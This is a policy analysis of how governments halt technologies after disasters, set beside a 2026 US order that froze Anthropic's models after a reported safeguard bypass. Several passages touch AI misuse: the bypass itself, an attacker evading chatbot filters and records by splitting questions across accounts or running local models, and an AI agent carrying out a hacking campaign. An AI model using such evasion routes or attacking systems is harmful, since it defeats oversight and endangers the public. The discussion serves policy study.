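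| Crews could not cope with the effects of a failed sensor | Eight new or revised emergency procedures, and more training |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning is standard on every MAX |
| A very rare computer fault could also move the stabilizer | A monitor detects and shuts down wrong commands |
| A repairer had miscalibrated the Lion Air plane's replacement sensor | An extra check after repairs, and a test of both sensors on each plane |

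The list let everyone tell when the grounding should end. More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review, and the agency's head, Steve Dickson, took the new training and flew the plane himself. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that he lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020. But many foreign regulators no longer took the agency's word and ran their own reviews, according to KUNC's *FAA clears Boeing 737 Max to return to the skies* (2020). Canada and the European Union let the plane return in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

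By January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding of the 737 MAX to cost more than $18 billion, and it stopped building the plane for about four months that year. Airbus, its main rival, delivered 863 aircraft in 2019, compared with Boeing's 380. But airlines kept their older 737s in service and passengers kept flying. Boeing also kept developing new aircraft, and its next large jet, the 777X, first flew in January 2020, while the MAX was still grounded.

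The crashes did change how Boeing's later aircraft were certified. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety approval work on the MAX on the FAA's behalf, and MCAS did not appear in the pilots' manual. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA more control over those employees and required manufacturers to disclose details of safety-critical systems. Airlines were still waiting for the 777X in late 2025, more than five years after its planned debut, partly because regulators examined it more strictly. The law also required aircraft certified after December 2022 to have modern cockpit warning systems, but Congress later exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements.

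### A shorter grounding with a longer tail

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had left out the four bolts that hold the panel in place. The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 171 similar planes. Airlines had to inspect each plane before flying it again, and the first returned to service about three weeks later.

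The FAA also barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month. The cap addressed how Boeing built its planes, so no single inspection could lift it, and it remained long after the grounding ended. Boeing's factories had so many problems that they did not reach 38 a month until the spring of 2025, so the cap probably did little to limit production for over a year. In October 2025 the FAA raised it to 42.

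### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The closest AI equivalent began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, on a Friday evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model anywhere in the world. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available, as Anthropic told customers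 that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The stated reason was that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the letter itself, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

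The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described a grave weakness that Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The government did not freeze OpenAI's or Google's models, although Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told reporters that it should expect similar behaviour from them.

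Some people suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The administration denied any connection. Its motives are hard for outsiders to determine, but halting only one of several similar products looks more like a judgement about a company than about a technology.

The legal basis was also in dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel to treat an AI model, and remote access to one, as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a question never sees the model's inner workings. One of Anthropic's customers,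 a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that asked developers to share models with the government voluntarily but gave it no power to block a release. Commerce used export law instead, and skipped review by other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). A government can evidently halt an AI product within hours using laws written for other purposes.

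### How the block ended

Officials gave differing accounts of what would end the lockdown. Sacks and another official indicated that Anthropic only had to fix the bypass. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Nobody published a list of conditions like the FAA's.

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

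In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before broad release. It also promised to share information about misuse quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. None of these commitments limits how capable the next model may be.

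Anthropic's repair was much narrower than Boeing's. The FAA made Boeing fix both the fault behind the two crashes and a rare computer failure that had played no part in them. The Commerce Department accepted a fix for one reported bypass of the model's safeguards, although Anthropic said openly that people would find others. The department may have had no better option, since no developer knows how to make safeguards impossible to evade. To make future disputes easier to settle, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

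### Did research at Anthropic stop?

No public evidence shows that Anthropic stopped training new models. The order named two finished models, and neither of the company's statements about it mentions an interruption to training.

It is less clear whether the order stopped internal use, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Export rules count anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident as a foreign person. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could cut off some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The blogger thezvi, in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who realised that restricting foreign staff might accidentally make the order "the first regulation on recursive self-improvement". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, says that Anthropic had to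 suspend its own access as well as the public's, but the post describes itself as low-confidence and is weak evidence on that point. The government tested the new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, which suggests that somebody was still running the model.

Even a complete loss of Mythos would have delayed Anthropic's research only briefly. The post cites an estimate that Mythos made the company's research 1.55 times as fast. It also cites employees' informal guesses of about four times, but Cunningham and colleagues consider self-reported figures of this kind too high. If every researcher had worked without any AI for the two weeks until 26 June, the company would have lost about five days of progress on the lower estimate and about ten and a half on the higher one. The actual loss was probably smaller, because American staff may have kept their access to Mythos and everyone could still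 use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

The government soon lifted the restriction on staff, the part of the order that affected research, before some of the others. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the letter of 26 June also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. They could legally use Mythos 5 again four days before the government cleared Fable 5 for the public.

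### The block on GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. On 26 June, under pressure from the administration, it confirmed that its new GPT-5.6 models would at first go only to a small group of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default". The company called the limit a short-term step and expected wider availability within weeks.

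This delayed the release of models that OpenAI had already built and demonstrated to officials. The limit covered only customers, so OpenAI could keep using the models to develop their successors. Companies may come to prefer a pause before release, since it can spare them the embarrassment of withdrawing a model that customers already depend on.

Some people expected the Anthropic order to spread to other companies, but within weeks the government had dropped the restriction on foreign staff even for Anthropic, the one company it had singled out. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argued that applying the same restrictions to every leading company could make developing frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal, because so many of the people who build them are foreign. That was a reasonable reading of the order on the night it appeared,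 since a general ban on foreign staff using frontier models would have restricted research itself, unlike a ban on sales.

### ChatGPT in Italy and Cruise in California

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, days after a leak exposed some ChatGPT users' details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy notices, an age question and a form for opting out of having personal data used for training.

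The complaint about training data challenged a basic part of how developers build such models, and a regulator that pressed it fully might have required OpenAI to start again with different data. Instead, OpenAI kept the models it had trained and added a form. Italians could still use rival chatbots, and some reached ChatGPT through VPNs that hid their location. No other European country imposed a similar block.

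The robotaxi company Cruise never recovered from its accident. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying in part that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

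Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, operated in the same city under the same state regulators and kept its permits. By October 2024 it was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. The accident ended one company's service while the technology expanded. A regulator that distrusts one company can punish it severely without questioning the industry, and passengers could still ride with Waymo. If an AI developer concealed an accident, officials might likewise treat the concealment as the main offence and let its competitors carry on.

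### When a halt spreads

In rarer cases, grounding one product does stop a technology, because it has only one supplier. Concorde was the only supersonic airliner in service when one crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Once authorities had grounded the rest, nobody could buy a supersonic flight. Concorde returned in November 2001, but its two airlines retired it in 2003 because it was expensive to maintain and had too few passengers. No airline has offered supersonic flights since.

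AI has several leading developers, so a similar outcome would require one of them to be far ahead. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5* argues that Anthropic had pulled clearly ahead by the spring of 2026. If so, a long block on its research would have slowed progress at the frontier, but only until a rival caught up, which might take months by the post's estimate. The chip industry is closer to having a single supplier, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. If its factories stopped, every developer would suffer, though the chips already in data centres would keep working.

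A halt can also spread if every product has the same defect. Airbus planes didn't have MCAS, so there was no reason to ground them. But the weakness that led to the Anthropic order was in the company's safeguards, and every developer's safeguards can fail. Anthropic warned that if the government applied the same standard across the industry, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments," though this warning concerned only releases.

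A defect shared by rival models gives officials a stronger reason to extend a halt to all of them, but also makes the halt far more disruptive. In June, officials left rival models on sale and accepted a limited repair. They might choose differently after an AI system had killed people, especially if investigators traced the deaths to something all the leading models share, such as how developers train them. If no one knew how to fix the defect, such a halt would have no obvious end date. Officials would have to keep it in place until researchers found a fix, or decide how much danger to accept.

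A halt does less harm when people have a good substitute. Airlines still had older 737s and Airbus planes, and Anthropic's customers still had its previous models and its competitors' latest ones. A government can easily impose a halt like these because it hurts almost nobody outside the company, but the activity continues. When there is no substitute, the activity stops, and the people who depended on it press for its return, as happened with Japan's reactors after Fukushima.

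To slow self-improvement, an order would have to remove the substitutes that AI researchers use as well as those available to customers. It would need to cover older models that can write code and run experiments, and comparable models at every other leading developer. The Commerce Department could send each company a letter much like the one it sent Anthropic, and Kessler told Congress that developers now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Those tools control who may access a model, so they would slow research at companies that rely on foreign staff, but an American team could keep using its own models to build better ones.

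## Which restrictions born of disasters last?

After a disaster, governments usually let the dangerous activity continue under new conditions, and those conditions can last for most of a century. Outright bans are rarer and often end within months. The few that have lasted for decades mostly covered things people could do without.

Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, traces crisis-driven regulation to the nineteenth century, when mining accidents led to workplace safety rules and railway accidents to mandatory safety equipment. Both industries continued. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book that Balleisen edited with three colleagues, describes how responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to new agencies and stricter standards.

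### Laws that let the activity continue

Congress created or extended a procedural regime, a lasting set of conditions on an activity, after each of these disasters.

| Disaster | Harm | American law | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Companies must show that a new drug is safe before selling it |
| Thalidomide, known by 1961 | More than 10,000 children with severe birth defects, few of them American | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 1962 | Companies must also prove that a drug works, and submit plans before testing it on people |
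| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | Thousands of deaths | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, 1986 | Companies must report the hazardous chemicals they store and release, and local officials must plan for emergencies |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | About 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Double hulls, plans for responding to spills, higher liability and a clean-up fund |

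Elixir Sulfanilamide was a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its maker, the S. E. Massengill Company, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and tested the flavour but not the safety. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, it killed 71 adults and 34 children, and companies at the time needed no government approval to sell a new drug. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

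The FDA had already been campaigning for a stronger law. *Part II*, a page of its official history, says it sought powers over food standards, false claims, cosmetics and factory inspections after Franklin Roosevelt's election. A bill had been before Congress since 1933, but the safety check on new drugs went into it only after the deaths, so the tragedy affected what the 1938 law contained as well as when it passed. Carpenter and Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars now commonly accept that new statutes follow tragedies.

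Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It never went on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for more evidence, so the 1938 law had worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing a drug bill mainly about prices, and after newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, a rewritten version passed within three months. Its best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with birth defects. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who think the new rules would not have caught thalidomide either. Laboratories seldom used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect, and a trial of ordinary size might have missed it.

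The 1962 law extended the FDA's control from drug sales to research, a step that took 24 years and a second disaster. Before testing a drug on people, a company now had to submit the results of animal tests and a plan for the human tests. The equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring permission to train a model as well as to release it.

The Oil Pollution Act, similarly, changed how companies shipped oil without limiting how much they shipped. New tankers needed double hulls, and the last single-hulled ones had until 2015 to leave American waters. The act contained one outright ban, which kept any ship that had spilled more than a million gallons since 22 March 1989 out of Prince William Sound, where the *Exxon Valdez* had run aground two days after that date.

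### Why procedures last

A procedure has defenders in the companies it regulates as well as in the agency that runs it. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book *Reputation and Power*, describes how FDA officials used one opportunity after another to extend their most important power, which was to keep new drugs off the market. Drug companies hired staff to handle applications and an industry grew up to run their clinical trials, and none of these people would gain from abolishing the rules.

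Regulators also have reasons to be cautious. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that officials are blamed when something they approved goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and are rarely blamed for rejecting something good.

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, concludes that American reforms outlast public attention when they break up the old arrangement of interests and lead people to make investments that depend on the new one. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and airlines rebuilt their networks around competition. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks but left Congress free to add new ones, which it did. By this reasoning, each double-hulled tanker that shipowners bought made the double-hull rule less likely to be repealed,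 because those owners did not want to compete with cheaper single-hulled ships.

Large companies may also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon compared 1957–61 with 1967–71. The number of firms that introduced at least one new drug fell from 51 to 23. The four largest firms' share of innovation, measured by early sales of new drugs, rose from 24% to 49%, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%. This doesn't prove that the largest firms wanted the rules, but they had less reason than small firms to fight them.

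Perhaps most important, customers hardly notice procedural requirements. After 1962, Americans could still buy medicines, and they could not feel the lack of drugs that no company had developed.

### How much can a procedure slow a field?

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of what the 1962 amendments cost. According to Econlib, an economics website, he found that companies introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and 16 a year in the decade after. To estimate how much of the fall the law had caused, he built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from demand, such as how many prescriptions doctors wrote. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962, used it to predict how many new drugs there would have been without the law, and attributed the whole gap between that prediction and the actual number to the amendments.

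Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that the model ignored everything else that might have made drugs harder to develop. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Safety testing was becoming more elaborate anyway. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott argued that firms would have tried fewer risky drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before the amendments passed.

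The FDA first replied that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. That defence is weak. Peltzman had checked ratings by three groups of experts, who classed fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962.

Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies worked with the same science and faced the same fear of thalidomide, but did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Using a fuller statistical analysis, they estimated that regulation had raised the average cost of a new American drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise.

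This is better evidence than Peltzman's, but the British figures begin only in 1960, so the starting point might be unusual. Britain also tightened its rules somewhat in 1963, which would make the estimate of the American law's effect too low. It seems likely that the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug and that the field would have slowed considerably without it.

Some drug testing moved abroad. Before 1966, 15 large American firms did nearly all their first human tests in the United States. By 1974 they tested about half of their new compounds abroad first, according to Grabowski and Vernon. Of the American discoveries that reached the British market in 1960–62, about one in ten reached the American market later than the British one or not at all. In 1972–74 the share was almost two in three.

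Rules like those for drugs would probably slow AI self-improvement less than they slowed drug research. The higher cost of drug research mainly drove out smaller firms, but a few very large companies already do most frontier AI research. Drug trials also take years because patients take years to recover, relapse or die, whereas AI companies can test a model much faster. Rules would slow AI research most if they made developers wait for an official's decision between one generation of models and the next.

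### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory since 1973, though no disaster caused the ban. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, traces it to opinion surveys about noise. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to find out what people would tolerate, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the booms.

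The ban did little harm to anyone powerful. Congress had already stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, so no American manufacturer had one to sell. Passengers could cross the country in ordinary jets, and Concorde could still fly supersonically over the Atlantic. The ban also lasted because American policies tend to stay in place once adopted. In close state referendums since 1900, passing a measure raised by more than 40 percentage points the chance that the policy was in force decades later.

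The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency was concerned about sonic booms in 1973 but banned supersonic speed over land because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom. The agency also let companies apply for permission to make supersonic test flights, so the best-known long ban on a technology allowed research from the beginning.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. A year later the agency proposed letting aircraft exceed the speed of sound over land if the pressure of their boom at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Operators would have to show by measurement or modelling that they could meet the limit. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that the public had until 17 August 2026 to comment, and the ban was still in force then. Congress was also considering its own bill, according to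 Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. If the rule takes effect, it will replace a ban that has lasted more than half a century with a procedure for showing that aircraft meet the limit.

### Europe's genetically modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law required it to stop. Approvals needed the support of member governments, and several refused to give it until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Nobody had shown that such crops had made anyone ill, but an accident in one industry can evidently cause a backlash against another. In 1996 the British government admitted, after years of reassuring the public, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef infected with "mad cow disease". American modified soya began arriving the same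 year, when Europeans had good reason to distrust official promises about food.

The moratorium ended when the EU, with its new rules in place, approved a modified sweetcorn for import. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

The end of the moratorium changed little for European farmers. They still grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and most of it is in Spain. Since 2015, EU law has let each country ban the cultivation of approved crops, and more than half have done so. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, citing the lack of acceptance in Europe.

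So a procedure can work almost like a ban if the people who run it have little reason to say yes. AI Impacts makes a similar argument about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. No law forbids these trials, but ethics boards became mandatory in much American research after the scandal of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Researchers did not run a challenge trial for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

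Europe was able to refuse genetically modified crops because it gave up little by doing so. Its farmers had productive conventional seeds, and its livestock still eat imported soya, most of it modified.

### Two halts to offshore drilling

In January 1969 an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and spilled about three million gallons of oil. California stopped leasing its own waters for drilling. Twelve years later, Congress barred the Interior Department from spending money on new leases off parts of the state's coast. Congress renewed and widened the ban every year until the ban covered most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and the eastern Gulf of Mexico.

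The ban on new offshore leases expired every autumn unless Congress renewed it, yet it lasted until 2008. Most moratoria lack organised defenders, but this one had coastal tourism businesses, fishing fleets and homeowners. It also didn't cover the central and western Gulf, where the industry most wanted to drill, and it let wells on existing leases keep producing. Support fell when petrol passed $4 a gallon. President George W. Bush lifted a parallel presidential ban in July 2008, and Congress let its own lapse at the end of September. Even so, the government held no new lease sales off the Atlantic or Pacific coasts through 2025.

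The Deepwater Horizon accident was much worse but led to a much shorter halt. In April 2010 the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and its well leaked for 87 days. The Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which idled 33 rigs. A judge blocked the order in June, and the department issued a new one in July but lifted it in October, several weeks early. Louisiana politicians of both parties had demanded its end because many local jobs depended on the rigs.

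The government replaced the halt with new rules. It broke up the agency that had both promoted and policed drilling, and required better well designs and equipment for capping a blowout. These requirements prolonged the delay by more than four months, and the government didn't issue the first new permit for the kind of drilling it had halted until the end of February 2011. By 2016 the Gulf was producing more oil than before the accident, and in 2019 the government loosened some of the new rules.

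The two halts differed mainly in how much they would have cost. The longer one covered places where drilling had barely begun, while the shorter one covered an industry that was already operating.

### Lists of abandoned technologies

These cases may give too gloomy a picture of restraint, because people remember technologies that exist and forget those that nobody built. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues this in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), noting that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive "death dust". Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more investigation.

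Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed, though she guesses they would have been valuable. They include genetically modified food, fracking, human cloning and human genetic modification. She also cites an American ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

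The lists show that economic incentives don't make every technology inevitable, but they are weaker evidence on whether a disaster can stop one. Many of Maas's examples involve cost, bureaucratic rivalry or a treaty, and the reasons are often unclear. He suggests that early American drivers gave up electric cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates the cases its researchers had investigated from those that only looked plausible. They had investigated just three: nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere).

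Geoengineering is the most relevant of these to AI self-improvement, because the restraint extended to research. Disapproval among climate scientists and environmental groups prevented even small experiments, mostly without legal bans. But the taboo depended on a small community. Once the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

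### What the lasting bans have in common

Substitutes matter for lasting bans, as they do when a single product is grounded. The supersonic ban, Europe's rejection of modified crops and the long drilling moratorium all left people with good substitutes, and even Germany had other sources of electricity when it gave up nuclear power. By contrast, workers idled by the 2010 drilling halt in the Gulf had no ready substitute for their jobs, and pressure to end the halt grew within weeks.

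Few companies stood to make a fortune by breaking these bans, either. AI Impacts gives uncertainty about who would have profited as the main reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation. Companies could not have charged people for a cooler climate, and much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as cleaner air. Strep A kills mostly in poor countries, where a vaccine would earn little. But companies already charge for AI and expect to charge far more for better models.

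Maas also finds that restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it could earn anything, or depended on a single institution that could cancel it. He finds these features weak or missing in AI. Each new model is useful as soon as it is finished, and several companies and governments would each have to give up the research.

Most of the lasting bans also let the activity continue elsewhere. Airliners could break the sound barrier over the sea, farmers in the Americas grew the genetically modified soya that Europe imported, and oil companies drilled in the Gulf. A similar exception would defeat a ban on AI self-improvement, since an intelligence explosion anywhere would affect everyone.

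Restrictions on AI would also be harder to enforce. People can hear a sonic boom, and inspectors can find an oil rig or test a maize plant, but AI self-improvement would be as hard to detect as a small underground nuclear test.

The strongest counterexample is the genetic modification of human embryos to be carried to birth. It could be valuable, yet many countries forbid it, and Grace notes that they have done so without explicit coordination. After a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, his own government imprisoned him. This shows that a strong enough taboo can hold even among rivals. But parents can already screen embryos for many inherited diseases without editing them. A country that edited embryos would also wait decades for any advantage, while one that pulled ahead in AI might benefit within months.

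A ban on self-improvement research would leave ordinary users their existing models, but developers, investors and armed forces would have no substitute for the research. The restriction most likely to last would therefore be a licensing system run by cautious officials who rarely approved the research, much as Europe's approval system has worked for genetically modified crops. Unlike a moratorium, it would not expire, and it would have an agency to defend it. But the deepwater permits show how soon officials can start approving applications when a large industry is waiting.

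## What kind of AI disaster could lead to a halt?

The AI disaster most likely to lead to a halt is a sudden, visible one that an AI system causes itself and that a simple fix couldn't keep from happening again. It would also have to frighten the governments of all the leading AI countries. A pandemic or cyberattack that criminals cause with a chatbot's help is probably more likely to happen, but people might not blame AI for it. If they did, they might want better AI for defence rather than a halt.

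People who worry about AI use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals the danger before the worst happens. Some of them expect a warning shot to be the main thing that persuades governments. Others think hoping for one is a bad reason to wait.

### Eight conditions

A disaster would have to meet roughly these conditions to lead to a halt:

1. It actually happens.
2. It happens while governments can still do something about AI.
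3. People feel it, through deaths, shortages or pictures they can't forget.
4. It strikes quickly enough that everyone pays attention at once.
5. It surprises people, since an event they already expected gives them little reason to change their minds.
6. People blame AI for it, rightly or wrongly.
7. They conclude that AI development should slow down.
8. Somebody has a workable proposal ready.

Most of these would apply to any focusing event, but alarm about AI is unusually hard to turn into opposition. A government frightened by an AI attack may well decide that it needs stronger AI to defend itself, whereas more oil would not have protected Alaska from another spill like the *Exxon Valdez*.

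*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, adds that the accident must not look easy to fix. People will be tempted to call it human error, or to assume that engineers can remove the faulty feature. The 737 MAX, for example, returned to service because the FAA could list what was wrong with it. The paper also notes that small accidents are likely but persuade few people to support a ban, while an accident large enough to persuade nearly everyone is much less likely and might leave nobody able to impose one.

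Here is how two of the most discussed disasters measure up.

| Condition | Pandemic started with AI's help | AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Uncertain | Yes |
| Early enough | Doubtful | Probably |
| People feel it | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful |
| Surprising | Yes | Only if unusually severe |
| Blamed on AI | Doubtful | Probably |
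| Turns people against AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Proposal ready | Partly | Partly |

### A pandemic that nobody can trace

A pandemic would easily be frightening enough, but it might be hard to link to AI. COVID-19 caused somewhere between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. An engineered virus need not carry any sign that its maker had used AI. The best evidence would be in an AI company's records of what its users asked. Companies mostly keep old conversations only when their filters have flagged them as dangerous, so a plot that got past the filters might also be missing from the records. A careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts, or run a freely downloadable model on a private computer. A company that did find evidence might prefer not to disclose it.

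Even if an attacker confessed to using AI to cause a pandemic, the public might not turn against AI research. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine AI companies responding that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands. The companies might add that they must now hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the attacker had tricked a chatbot into helping, they might say that a smarter one would have seen through the trick.

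That seems a plausible guess, because people in a pandemic want vaccines and AI may well help design them. Lawmakers would probably also consider narrower remedies, such as checks on companies that sell made-to-order DNA or limits on publishing powerful models. The emergency would take up most of lawmakers' time, while AI researchers could keep working at their computers.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat COVID-19 as a failed warning. They argue that if there was even a small chance that a laboratory leak had killed millions, governments should have banned the riskiest virus research, yet as of August 2025 such work continued largely unhindered around the world. This slightly understates the response in the United States, where the president ordered a suspension of federal funding for such work in May 2025, though that was more than five years after the outbreak.

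### A cyberattack that people half expected

The public feels a cyberattack only if it interrupts daily life for long enough. In May 2021 criminals locked up the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut the pipeline and paid a $4.4 million ransom, and drivers queued for petrol across the region. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. That attack was technically more impressive, but few people outside the security profession remember it.

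Investigators could prove AI's role in a cyberattack more easily than its role in a pandemic. AI agents work faster than human hackers can, which leaves evidence that an AI was involved, and the company whose model the attackers used may report them. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that an AI agent built on its model had carried out most of a hacking campaign.

Cyberattacks have been growing for years, and films and experts have long told people to expect worse. If each attack is slightly more damaging than the last, the public may never decide that things have changed. When an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was not clear at first whether AI had been involved.

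Anthropic also justified still building models that can do this with the standard argument that the same abilities are crucial for defence. That argument would weaken if attacks kept succeeding despite AI defences. It would be strongest if the attacker were a hostile government, because the public would then be angry at that government and ask for better weapons.

### Will AI systems fail visibly?

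An AI system that did serious harm of its own accord would get more of the blame than one that helped an attacker. Whether a disaster of that kind will happen in time to prompt a halt depends on how AI systems fail.

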